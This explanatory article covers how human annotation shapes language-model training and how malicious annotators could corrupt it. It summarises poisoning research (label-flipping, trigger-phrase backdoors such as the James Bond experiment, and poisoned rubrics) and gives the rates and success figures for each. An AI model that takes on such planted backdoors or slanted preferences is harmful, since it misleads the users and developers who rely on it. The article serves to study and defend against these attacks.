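# Malicious and compromised human annotators in the training of AI models

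## How companies collect human labels and demonstrations

Data annotators are paid to write, compare, score and check the examples that developers use to train AI models. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The model gains knowledge and fluency from this stage, but it does not yet reliably answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Developers train it to do both in a later, much smaller stage, and much of the material for that stage comes from annotators. Most annotators work on contract for vendors, companies that recruit them and deliver their work to developers.

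Annotators make mistakes when they are rushed or confused, and developers have long had ways to correct for these errors. A malicious annotator deliberately gives wrong or slanted work to change what the model learns. For example, they might try to make it favour a political position, recommend a product, or misbehave when a user types a particular phrase. A group acting together, one person with several accounts, or somebody inside the vendor could attempt the same thing.

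A small amount of human work can change a model a great deal. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the work of about 40 contractors it found through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared a small version of InstructGPT with GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained in this way. Annotators preferred the small model's answers, although it had less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

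### From the instructions to the trained model

InstructGPT is an old model, but OpenAI documented it closely enough that a reader can follow a piece of annotation work from start to finish. The work begins with instructions, which tell annotators what counts as a good answer. For its final evaluations, OpenAI told annotators to rank a truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one in most cases. They were to prefer the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. While collecting the training data, however, OpenAI had told annotators to put helpfulness first. An honest annotator could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at different times. Anyone who can edit the instructions can change the work of every annotator on a project without corrupting any of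 them.

Companies next collect *prompts*, the requests that the model has to answer. Some of OpenAI's prompts came from customers and some from annotators. Annotators supplied 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts for demonstrations, while customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 for comparisons. The author of a prompt chooses the subject on which the model will train and the wording that will be paired with a given kind of answer. One person's text can also appear in several training items, because OpenAI had annotators write an instruction with several worked examples, then built multiple items from it using different sets of those examples. OpenAI was stricter with customers and accepted no more than 200 prompts from any one account, which limited a customer's contribution share, the fraction of a dataset that one person or group produces.

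Suppose the prompt is "Write a story about a wise frog", which OpenAI used as an illustration in its instructions. To make a demonstration, an annotator writes the story, and this *text* is what the model will imitate. In supervised fine-tuning, the training program takes the prompt and the story up to some point and looks up the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's actual next token (a word or piece of a word). It then adjusts the parameters to raise that probability, and does the same for every token in the story. Written out, the program minimises

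$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where *x* is the prompt and *y₁, y₂* and so on are the tokens of the annotator's answer. Nothing in this formula separates a true sentence from a false one, so the model learns a planted falsehood by the same rule as it learns grammar. OpenAI ran through its demonstrations 16 times.

Even when everyone is honest, a model that only imitates people's demonstrations struggles to outdo them (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). But a person can judge an answer without being able to write one as good, so developers also collect preference comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several frog stories, and an annotator chooses the best one. This choice is the *label*. To save time, OpenAI showed annotators between four and nine answers at once and asked them to rank them, which yields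 between 6 and 36 pairs. A false label need not look suspicious, since OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

In commercial projects a second person usually checks the work. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 annotators for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese on the news site ifeng (凤凰网) as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One of them, identified by the pseudonym Katya, spent hours on each task before other workers reviewed it. A dishonest reviewer can use the *review decision* to pass bad work, or to reject good work selectively and bias what remains. The vendor then gathers the accepted prompts, texts and labels into a *delivery file* for the developer. An employee, subcontractor or intruder with access to that file can alter it after all reviews are finished.

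From the comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answer A has the score *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B the score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

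$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If one frog story scores 3 and another scores 1, the difference is 2 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

Training does this calculation in reverse. It starts with the answers annotators chose and finds the scores that make those choices most probable. If 88 of 100 annotators prefer the first story, the best-fitting gap is about 2. If ten of those 88 reverse their labels, the count becomes 78 to 22 and the gap falls to about 1.3, but the first story still scores higher. Putting the second story ahead would take 39 reversals, or three if the honest count had been 52 to 48. A few false labels are therefore most likely to change which story scores higher when honest annotators are closely divided. These numbers illustrate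 the principle but do not predict how many annotators an attack would need, because a real reward model has to generalise across thousands of different prompts, often with only one label for each pair.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the model towards answers with higher scores. OpenAI used 31,144 training prompts for this step, none with human labels. The reward model in effect applies the annotators' judgments, including their errors, to answers that nobody has read. Demonstrations also influence this step, because OpenAI built its reward model from a model already trained on demonstrations and subtracted a penalty from the score when the new model drifted too far from the one fine-tuned on demonstrations.

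Direct preference optimization skips the reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with a measure of how much more probable an answer is under the model being trained than under a frozen copy of the starting model, then adjusts the model until the formula fits the annotators' choices. This saves the developer a step but leaves no separate reward model to test. Kaufmann and colleagues count being able to test the reward model by itself among the advantages of having one.

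### The annotators, then and now

OpenAI had 40 annotators, few enough to know individually. Its researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and used a screening test to choose the annotators who wrote the training data. They compared each candidate's rankings and judgements of sensitive content with their own, looking for roughly 75% agreement. They also graded candidates' answers to delicate prompts, with a rough threshold of 6 out of 7. A test like this selects for skill and shared judgement, but it is weak evidence of candidates' intentions, because a person who planned to slant the work later would have every reason to do well.

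If the 40 annotators had divided the work evenly, each would have written about 320 demonstrations and ranked answers to about 830 prompts, or 2.5% of the total. Half of the demonstrations for prompts that annotators wrote themselves were 18 tokens or shorter, about the length of a sentence.

By 2026 the same work employed tens of thousands of people. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor founded in 2023 by three 19-year-olds, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to Dzieza's account on 凤凰网. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places them in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its competitors include Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Scale AI claims a pool of more than 700,000 people with degrees.

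These numbers count different things, and nearly all of them come from the vendors. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, claims more than five million experts for the company's network in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), which also announces a $20 billion valuation. The weekly workforce is well under one percent of five million, so most of those experts cannot be working in any given week. Pay gives a better idea of who is active. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Mercor also advertises average earnings of more than $95 an hour. If both figures hold, the average annotator works about an hour and a half a day, or ten hours a week. Hours vary widely around that average, and Fortune (2026) found that some contractors work about ten hours a week while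 others work 40 or more. Mercor told the magazine that it had hired 30,000 contractors during 2025, 80% of them in the United States.

An annotator's influence depends on their share of the work on a single project, which can be much larger than one in 30,000. Katya's first project had a few hundred people. Other projects are divided into small teams, and one team may write all of a model's training data about an imaginary company.

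Vendors now look for professional knowledge more than general good sense. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) takes its headline figure from a job advertisement for civil rights attorneys. Others were for chefs, archivists, private detectives, police chiefs, wildlife scientists and, in one case, a specialist in the humour of North American teenagers. A model can improve at coding by trial and error because a program can check whether its code runs. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on getting professionals to write tests for such work.

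The professionals write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer must meet. A rubric for a legal memo might require the answer to name the controlling case, state the filing deadline correctly and warn the client about a particular risk. An annotator commonly writes the prompt, an ideal answer and the rubric together, and other annotators grade the rubric or use it to score a model's answers. Some also write out their reasoning step by step, as a chatbot does, for the model to imitate. Developers keep using a rubric after the annotator has finished writing it, so a wrong criterion skews the score of every answer graded with it in the same direction.

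The largest of these tasks imitate whole workplaces. Dzieza describes teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers who receive their own email accounts and calendars and produce a hundred or more documents about a fictional business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team uses the documents to devise tasks at which current models fail, then writes rubrics and ideal answers for them. Any false figure in the first team's files, deliberate or accidental, passes into the second team's work.

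Supervision has thinned as the workforce has grown. Mercor has a little over 400 employees, roughly one for every 75 annotators active in a week, so much of the checking falls to other contractors. In an account excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler recalled typing rubrics into a shared database and waiting in line on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Fowler joined and lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. A developer that buys from several vendors may therefore receive one person's work through more than one of them, and unless the vendors compare names, it will mistake that person for several independent annotators.

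Annotators rarely know whose model they are training. Managers refer only to "the client", and projects have code names. This makes it harder for a malicious annotator to target a particular company, though someone with a general aim, such as promoting a political view, doesn't need to know the client. The secrecy also makes it harder for honest annotators to notice when a project's instructions have an odd purpose.

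### What AI feedback has replaced

Models now do part of the judging. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model compares two answers using a list of written principles. These comparisons replaced human ones on whether an answer was harmful, while people still judged which answers were helpful. Automatic tests play a similar role for code. A model can also score answers against a rubric, so a person only has to write the criteria once instead of scoring each of the thousands of answers that training produces.

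People still supply much of what the automatic judges depend on: principles and rubrics, ideal answers, records of how a profession does its work, and prompts that current models fail on. Finding these prompts takes an annotator time and imagination. A model may solve an advanced physics problem and then advise a passenger to change between two railway lines that never meet. Foody expects demand for this work to spread from AI laboratories to ordinary companies that want to test and train models on their own procedures.

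Vendors' contracts forbid annotators to use AI, but some annotators use it anyway. One retail specialist in Dzieza's feature had to invent tasks that a model would fail, and the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half. The specialist began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a prompt so that they could not answer it, then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

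## What separates a malicious annotator from a careless or dissenting one

The retail specialist who used chatbots to write tasks broke a contract, and the developer may have received worse data as a result. But the specialist was trying to keep up with a shrinking time limit and, unlike a malicious annotator, had no plan for what the model should learn.

Honest annotators also expect their work to change the model, so malice involves deception as well. A malicious annotator knows that the work departs from what the developer asked for but presents it as genuine. The difference would show if annotators learned that the developer would pay for their labels and then delete them. A careless annotator would make the same mistakes, someone cheating for pay would take the same shortcuts, and a sincere dissenter would give the same opinion. Only the malicious annotator would no longer have a reason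 to answer falsely.

Someone who secretly slants labels to make a model kinder to animals is malicious in this sense, even if the cause is good. So is someone who takes a bribe to slant them, because the briber is paying for the effect on the model. Coercion is harder to classify, since an annotator who gives false labels under threat knows they are false, but the aim is that of whoever made the threat. When an intruder takes over an account, its owner may not know.

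### What each looks like in the data

A developer or vendor can see an annotator's answers, how long they took and perhaps where the annotator logged in. It has to infer the annotator's aim from these records, which look similar for several kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Aim | Usual traces | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Get through the work | Scattered errors, more of them on long or confusing tasks | A saboteur who answers at random |
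| Cheating for pay | Earn more for less effort | Very fast work, repeated or generated text, invented facts | A saboteur who plants plausible falsehoods |
| Sincere dissent | Give an honest judgement | Steady disagreement on a few subjects, ordinary work on the rest | A campaign to slant the model on those subjects |
| Coerced or hijacked account | Serve the coercer or intruder | A sudden change in accuracy, style or working hours | An honest annotator who is ill, tired or new to a project |
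| Malice | Change the model | Any of the above, or a few errors among good work | Any of the above |

The most detailed study of these traces, *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues, 2015), used an ordinary online survey. The researchers paid 1,000 people 20 cents each to answer 34 questions on the platform CrowdFlower. They included two easy test questions with known answers, and 432 people failed at least one. Only 335 people passed both and answered all the other questions perfectly. Five experts read the answers of the remaining 665 and sorted them into types.

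"Fast deceivers" typed gibberish or pasted the same text into several boxes. "Rule breakers" followed only part of an instruction, for example by giving too few keywords. These two types made up more than 70% of the 665. Another 13% were "smart deceivers", who followed the format but gave meaningless answers, such as entering "one, two, three" when asked for keywords describing the kind of task they liked. The experts also found a few people who did not meet the survey's entry requirements, and about 6% who gave valid answers but made a mistake on a test question.

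The smart deceivers matter most for sabotage, because they tried to avoid detection. They worked more slowly than the fast deceivers, so a check on speed would have caught fewer of them. Judging from the reported percentages, roughly half of them passed both test questions. Many other participants began with acceptable answers and then stopped trying, usually by the fourth of seven open-ended questions. A sudden fall in quality is therefore weak evidence that somebody has hijacked an account.

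Gadiraju and colleagues call these people malicious, but they use the word for anyone with an ulterior motive that departs from the instructions. The participants had no model to corrupt, and most seem to have wanted easy money. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell from the answers what anyone intended.

### Cheating on real training projects

Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" project was supposed to supply Google with training data from specialists. In 2025, Sam Blum reported in Inc. on the project's internal documents. According to Landymore's summary in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the project between March 2023 and April 2024 with what the documents called spam: gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot.

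A former manager who approved other people's work told Blum that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to one team, where they spammed every task. Many spammers still got paid. Some whom Scale caught came back using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Scale's memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes honest people in those countries and does little to stop anyone who already has a VPN.

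Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne said the story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale had safeguards to "detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers" (quoted in *AI Management*, 2025). Inc. said bad data may have reached Google but did not settle whether it had. Both accounts could be true, since Scale could have paid a spammer and later deleted the spam. The case is good evidence that cheats got into the workforce and earned money, but much weaker evidence that their work trained a Google model.

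Two years later, annotators on OpenAI projects were losing their jobs for pasting in chatbot output. Cox (2026) interviewed three of them for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* and obtained internal documents. One document put the workforce on some projects at more than ten thousand. One annotator said using AI was about the only offence that got people removed quickly, and that "tons" had been caught. Another had used it for "a little boost" and received a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

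On Bulba, Scale advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a program that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. The later guidance that Cox obtained forbids reviewers to use such programs because they are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, telltale punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They may not tell annotators what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their chatbot use. This also makes it hard for an honest annotator who writes like a chatbot to contest the suspicion.

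### Hard cases

An annotator who pastes chatbot output is cheating to get paid for less work, even if the result damages the model. The damage can be hard to see because annotators who put the same question to the same chatbot may submit the same mistake, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warn in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that handing the work to chatbots defeats the purpose of human oversight.

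Using a chatbot to write an answer becomes malicious if the annotator asks it to include a falsehood. The answer would show the same signs of machine writing as a careless annotator's. A reviewer who noticed those signs would dismiss the annotator for using AI and might never find the falsehood, so a vendor's count of dismissals for AI use could include undetected saboteurs.

Whether a label driven by political conviction is malicious depends partly on the instructions. Suppose an annotator compares two answers about rent control and marks down the one that supports it. If the developer asked which answer the annotator found more convincing, this is an honest reply. If the developer asked which answer presented both sides more fairly, the label might reflect a sincere but biased idea of fairness, or a deliberate attempt to spread the annotator's own view. Only the deliberate attempt is malicious.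 An annotator who slightly prefers one answer but reports a strong preference so that it counts for more falls into a grey area, because the label is exaggerated but still favors the answer they sincerely prefer.

Treating every unusual political label as an attack would discard honest disagreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews research showing that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which language they label toxic. On subjective tasks, models that preserve individual annotators' views can outperform models trained on the majority's answer. A developer that keeps only annotators who agree with it may also introduce a slant. Casper and colleagues cite studies that found ChatGPT models more politically biased after training on human feedback. They note that OpenAI had selected annotators for agreement with its researchers, but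 say the exact cause of the bias is unclear.

Gadiraju and colleagues suggest asking a suspected smart deceiver the same question again in different words. This should expose people who guess, because their answers will change. It would not distinguish a dissenter from a disciplined saboteur, since both can answer consistently.

Honest annotators can also make the same mistake as a group. For example, a team might read an instruction to prefer "safe" answers as meaning that they should prefer refusals whenever a question concerns medicine. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which the search for text that meets certain constraints leads annotators to favour evasive answers. The team's labels would agree with one another and be wrong in the same direction, as a colluding group's would. Correcting the instruction is a useful test, because honest annotators should then change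 their labels. Colluders might change theirs too, but they would have to give up the attack to do so.

Sometimes annotators may share a bias without having misread anything. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress or distressing material could change what annotators reward. If *p<sub>s</sub>* is the probability that an annotator in state *s* prefers answer A, the training data reflects the average over all the states in which people worked:

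$$\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_s[p_s].$$

Suppose 60% of rested annotators prefer a blunt, accurate answer to a soothing one, but only 45% of exhausted annotators do. If exhausted people supply three-quarters of the labels, then 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 45%, or about 49%, of the labels favor the blunt answer, and the soothing one narrowly wins. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not correct this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer the idea as a hypothesis to test and have not shown that it affected any particular model.

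An outsider could also lead annotators to make the same error by editing a project's instructions. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found that Scale managed projects for Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs, some of them editable.

### Sabotage on the public record

The clearest public admission of sabotage by a paid annotator comes from a fourth person whom Cox interviewed. This annotator had worked on models for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage training. At other times the annotator paid no attention and chose at random. The annotator had felt guilty about the work at first and said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

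The same annotator can therefore count as malicious for some answers and careless for others. Deliberately choosing the worst answer was malicious. Choosing at random was malicious only if the annotator meant it to harm the model, and was otherwise careless. A vendor could not tell which by looking at the random choices. Low pay or a justified grievance would not change the classification. A worker who does poor work out of resentment is careless, but one who gives false answers so that the model will fail is malicious.

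This is weak evidence of an effective attack. The annotator is anonymous, and Cox reports no measurement of the labels' effect on any model. The annotator also doubted that the labels made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers. The shortage of known cases does not show that sabotage is rare, because successful saboteurs have little reason to confess, and vendors that catch one may record the problem only as poor-quality work.

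The evidence that some people have the motive is better. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners faulty code to hide in their pages for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. Its organisers openly say that they want to damage AI systems, and a source told The Register that the organisers work for major US AI companies. Their method does not involve annotation, but people with the same aim could take annotation jobs.

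Grievance without sabotage is much more common in the public record than sabotage. In 2026 Meta moved engineers, many of them against their will, into a data-labeling unit of about 6,500 people, and those transferred began calling themselves draftees. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* reports that one employee hijacked a company livestream to insult an executive, but it reports no sabotage of the labels.

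An attacker might be able to recruit annotators who have no grievance. In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) used one online task to hire people to attack another, and about a third were willing. These were anonymous crowd workers doing small jobs, and a lawyer earning hundreds of dollars an hour has more to lose. Still, the result suggests that a vendor should not estimate the risk solely from how many annotators would commit sabotage unprompted.

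### From fraud to sabotage

If people with false credentials could submit gibberish and collect their pay in the Bulba case, someone who submitted careful, plausible falsehoods should have had an even easier time. Quality checks are designed to catch signs of low effort, such as haste and repetition, but a saboteur may be willing to work hard. They could do excellent work on most tasks and corrupt only the few that matter to them.

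An annotator who cheats for money succeeds once paid, while a saboteur succeeds only if the corrupted work passes every later filter, enters the training data and changes the model as intended. If Scale removed the spam before delivery, as it says, the cheats kept their money, but a saboteur using the same methods would not have affected the model.

A saboteur must judge answers more precisely than a careless annotator, but also does more damage. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers, and honest annotators choose the better one 80% of the time. If ten of the 100 answer at random, the expected count is 77 to 23. If those ten always choose the worse answer, it is 72 to 28. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores falls from about 1.4 to 1.2 with the random answers and to 0.9 with the deliberately wrong ones. Random answers shrink the expected gap but don't reverse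 it while any honest annotators remain, whereas it reverses once 38 of the 100 deliberately choose the worse answer.

Consistent errors do more damage than inconsistent ones, but they also give a vendor a pattern to find. A saboteur who cares about one subject needs to receive tasks on it, while a cheat can profit from any task. Cheats can still push a model in one direction by accident, for instance if many of them always choose the longer answer to save time.

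The need for precision is a weaker objection when annotators choose their own prompts. Casper and colleagues point out that Anthropic let annotators talk with its models about any subject. A malicious annotator could use a particular phrase in some of those conversations and prefer harmful answers whenever it appeared. The model might then learn a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that the phrase triggers. Honest annotators would have little reason to use the phrase, so few of their labels would counteract the malicious ones.

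Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether such an attack was feasible, but they noted that a similar attack had worked with very few examples when researchers trained models on written instructions and answers. They classed the problem as tractable, meaning that developers could reasonably address it by improving how they collect and use human feedback.

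## How much each kind of task lets one annotator control

An annotator who writes the prompts can plant a rare phrase in the training data, but one who only compares supplied answers cannot. The table lists seven common kinds of task, roughly in order of how much control they give the annotator.

| Task | What the annotator chooses | What a checker can compare it with | Training examples one act affects |
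|---|---|---|---|
| Label from a fixed list | One of the listed options | Other annotators' labels, or a known answer | One |
| Preference between supplied answers | Which answer wins | Other annotators' choices, although honest people often disagree | One pair, or 36 pairs if the annotator ranks nine answers |
| Numerical rating | A point on a scale | Other ratings, allowing for strict and lenient annotators | One |
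| Preference on the annotator's own prompt | The subject, the wording and the winner | A second opinion on the winner, but no second version of the prompt | Usually one pair |
| Edit | Which words to change, and how | The original text | One text, plus one pair if the model also learns to prefer the edited version |
| Demonstration | The whole answer | Reference works and a reviewer's opinion | One text |
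| Rubric | The criteria and their weights | Scores for answers that people have already judged | Every answer graded with it |

These tasks can be compared in *bits*. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A preference between two answers carries at most one bit, a label from a list of five up to 2.3, and a rating from 1 to 7 up to 2.8. InstructGPT's annotators could put nine answers in 362,880 orders, so one ranking could carry up to about 18.5 bits.

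An annotator who writes a 300-word answer controls far more. If the annotator has only four equally plausible ways to continue at each word, each word carries two bits and the answer carries 600, enough for specific claims, names, dates and turns of phrase that the model may repeat. An InstructGPT annotator who ranked nine answers to each of 830 prompts would have supplied at most about 15,300 bits, as much as about 26 written answers of that length.

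Bits measure how much choice an annotator has, not how much harm they can do. Replacing one word of a 300-word text with one of a thousand others takes about 18 bits. Rewriting the whole text in a friendlier tone takes hundreds, but the single-word edit could do more harm, for example by changing a drug dose from 5 milligrams to 50. One annotator's influence also depends on how the developer combines the annotators' responses. If four annotators rate an answer 6 and a fifth rates it 1, the average falls to 5, but a single dissenter in a majority vote of five doesn't change the result.

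### When the attacker can only reverse labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tested whether reversed preference labels could make a model long-winded. Companies often charge by the token, so longer answers cost users more. They used LLaMA-7B, a small open model, and a public dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. Their method, RankPoison, reversed 5% of the labels, selecting pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer and the reversal would do little damage to safety training.

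The model poisoned with RankPoison gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 tokens to 86. Reversing the same number of labels at random, again among pairs where the longer answer had lost, produced longer answers on only 57% of prompts. It also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison. Choosing the labels carefully had more of the intended effect and was harder to notice.

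RankPoison failed when it reversed only 1% of the labels, and needed about 3% to work. The researchers also tried to lengthen only the answers to questions beginning with "How". The model gave longer answers to 70% of those questions, but also to 54% of the others. The reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer to "How" questions fell from 71% to 60%, which a developer could have noticed by testing those questions separately. RankPoison also needs a clean reward model and the freedom to choose which labels to reverse from the whole dataset, and an ordinary annotator has neither.

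Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, gave the attacker the narrower goal of making the reward model score one particular answer above or below the others. They again used LLaMA-7B and comparisons about harm, and reversed labels on answers similar to the target. Reversing 0.3% of the labels, or about 90 out of 30,000, gave a 100% success rate in promoting the answer that a clean reward model had scored lowest. After reinforcement learning, the model chose a randomly selected target answer less than 1% of the time without the attack, 93% of the time with 1% of labels reversed, and 99% with 5% reversed.

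The two experiments used related data and the same base model, so the difference in goal probably explains much of the gap. Every comparison in the dataset provides evidence about whether longer answers are better, so an attacker targeting length must outweigh thousands of honest labels. Far fewer comparisons provide evidence about one particular answer. The dataset also made it easier to target a particular answer, because many of its comparisons reused the same answers.

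Wu and colleagues' attack was less successful in simulated robot tasks and Atari games. In two of the three robot tasks, it succeeded just over 50% of the time when 10% of the labels were reversed. In Atari games, the best attack succeeded nearly 50% of the time with 5% reversed. The language model result comes from a single run, because repeating it would have cost too much.

Three defences had little effect on the language model attack: removing statistical outliers, removing the labels that fitted the reward model worst, and adding randomness to the data. Adding randomness worked better on product recommendations, where it cut the success rate of promoting a product from 100% to about 60% with 10% of labels reversed. Wu and colleagues point out that reading every label would not reliably expose the attack either, because preferences have no gold standard to check them against.

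Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, help to explain why the choice of labels matters so much. Suppose a reward model describes each answer by a fixed list of *n* features and learns only how much weight to give each one. For comparison *i*, let φ<sub>i</sub> be the difference between the two answers' features and θ<sub>i</sub> the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. The labels then affect the best-fitting weights only through the total

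$$\sum_i \phi_i\,\theta_i,$$

which is a list of *n* numbers. Any two sets of labels with the same total produce the same reward model. One dataset they used has 160,800 comparisons, while one of their models has 4,096 features. Many different sets of labels therefore give the same total, and an attacker can look for the one that needs the fewest reversals.

This search cut the number of labels RankPoison had to reverse by 20–30% on that dataset and by 8–13% on one with about 74,000 comparisons. It made no difference to the number on a dataset of fewer than 4,000. Reversing fewer labels sometimes weakened the attack. In one model, the average increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. The method also assumes that the attacker can see every comparison in the dataset, as someone inside a vendor might.

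### When the attacker supplies the text

In these experiments the attacker had to work with answers that somebody else had supplied, but *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) let the attacker supply whole examples, each with a text and the correct response to it. The researchers placed 100 examples mentioning James Bond among roughly 5,000 others to make a model treat any text with that name as positive. The trained model classified 92.8% of negative texts about Bond as positive, across 13 tasks to which the attacker had added no examples. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

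Those 100 examples had false labels, with hostile passages marked as positive. Wan and colleagues then repeated the attack using only correct labels, and it still worked 55.6% of the time with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. A checker who relabelled every example would have found no mistakes, because the attacker's influence came only from the choice of texts. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes another attack that alters the instruction but not the response. An annotator who writes prompts can therefore influence a model even if somebody else supplies every label.

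An attacker who works on many kinds of task would also have more reach than one who works on a single narrow project. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make a model fail at anything involving the chosen name. When they spread 756 poisoned examples over two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points when the name appeared, barely more than the 8.1 points that a clean model lost. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

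Filtering worked better here than it had against reversed preferences. Wan and colleagues trained a model briefly and removed the 6.3% of examples that it fitted worst, which included half of the poisoned ones. Retraining on the rest cut the attack's success to 35.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by three points. Filtering early mattered because after six passes through the data, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have required discarding 53% of the training set.

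The Bond examples were for classification tasks, so a checker could tell which label was right. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) studied poisoned demonstrations for open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, a small fraction of poisoned examples could make a model insert advertisements or refuse too many requests.

These early experiments used small models and differed in goals and data, so their percentages do not show which format is most dangerous. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct comparison in *LLM Hypnosis*. They tried to teach a 7-billion-parameter model about an invented animal called a wag, using 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them poisoned. When the attacker supplied the false answers directly, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated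 it in 93% of open-ended ones.

The researchers then limited the attacker to writing prompts and voting on the model's own answers. The prompts sometimes led the model to produce the false claim, and the attacker voted for it whenever it appeared. After the attack, the model chose the falsehood in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. When asked an open-ended question, however, it reverted to what it had learned before the attack. Even after the researchers poisoned half of a larger set of 10,000 examples, it repeated the falsehood only 16% of the time.

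Votes were much more effective at reinforcing a harmful behavior that the model could already produce. The same restricted attack made the model write insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. A model trained on millions of programs can already write insecure code, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. The facts about the wag were new to the model, so the attacker had to insert them through the prompts. Hillel and colleagues were studying ordinary users, but an annotator who chats with a model and rates its replies has the same abilities.

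The result also depends on the training method. Under direct preference optimization, the restricted attack scored only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used this method with 10% of the pairs poisoned to make a model hostile to AI when the subject came up. The models learned to favour the hostile answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts.

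### The leverage of rubric writers

If training produces 16 answers to a prompt in each of ten rounds, one false criterion in that prompt's rubric affects 160 scores. Some developers also use general rubrics, which a model acting as judge follows when it compares answers for every prompt in a dataset.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, measured how much someone could reduce a judge's accuracy by editing a general rubric. The edits had to keep the judge at least as accurate on a benchmark of comparisons that people had already labelled, while making it less accurate on a different set. In the most extreme case, accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%, so a developer who checked it would have approved the new rubric. On the other set, which concerned harmful content, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 54.7%. That is 279 fewer correct labels per 1,000 comparisons,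 and an annotator working on one comparison at a time would have had to reverse at least that many labels to do the same damage.

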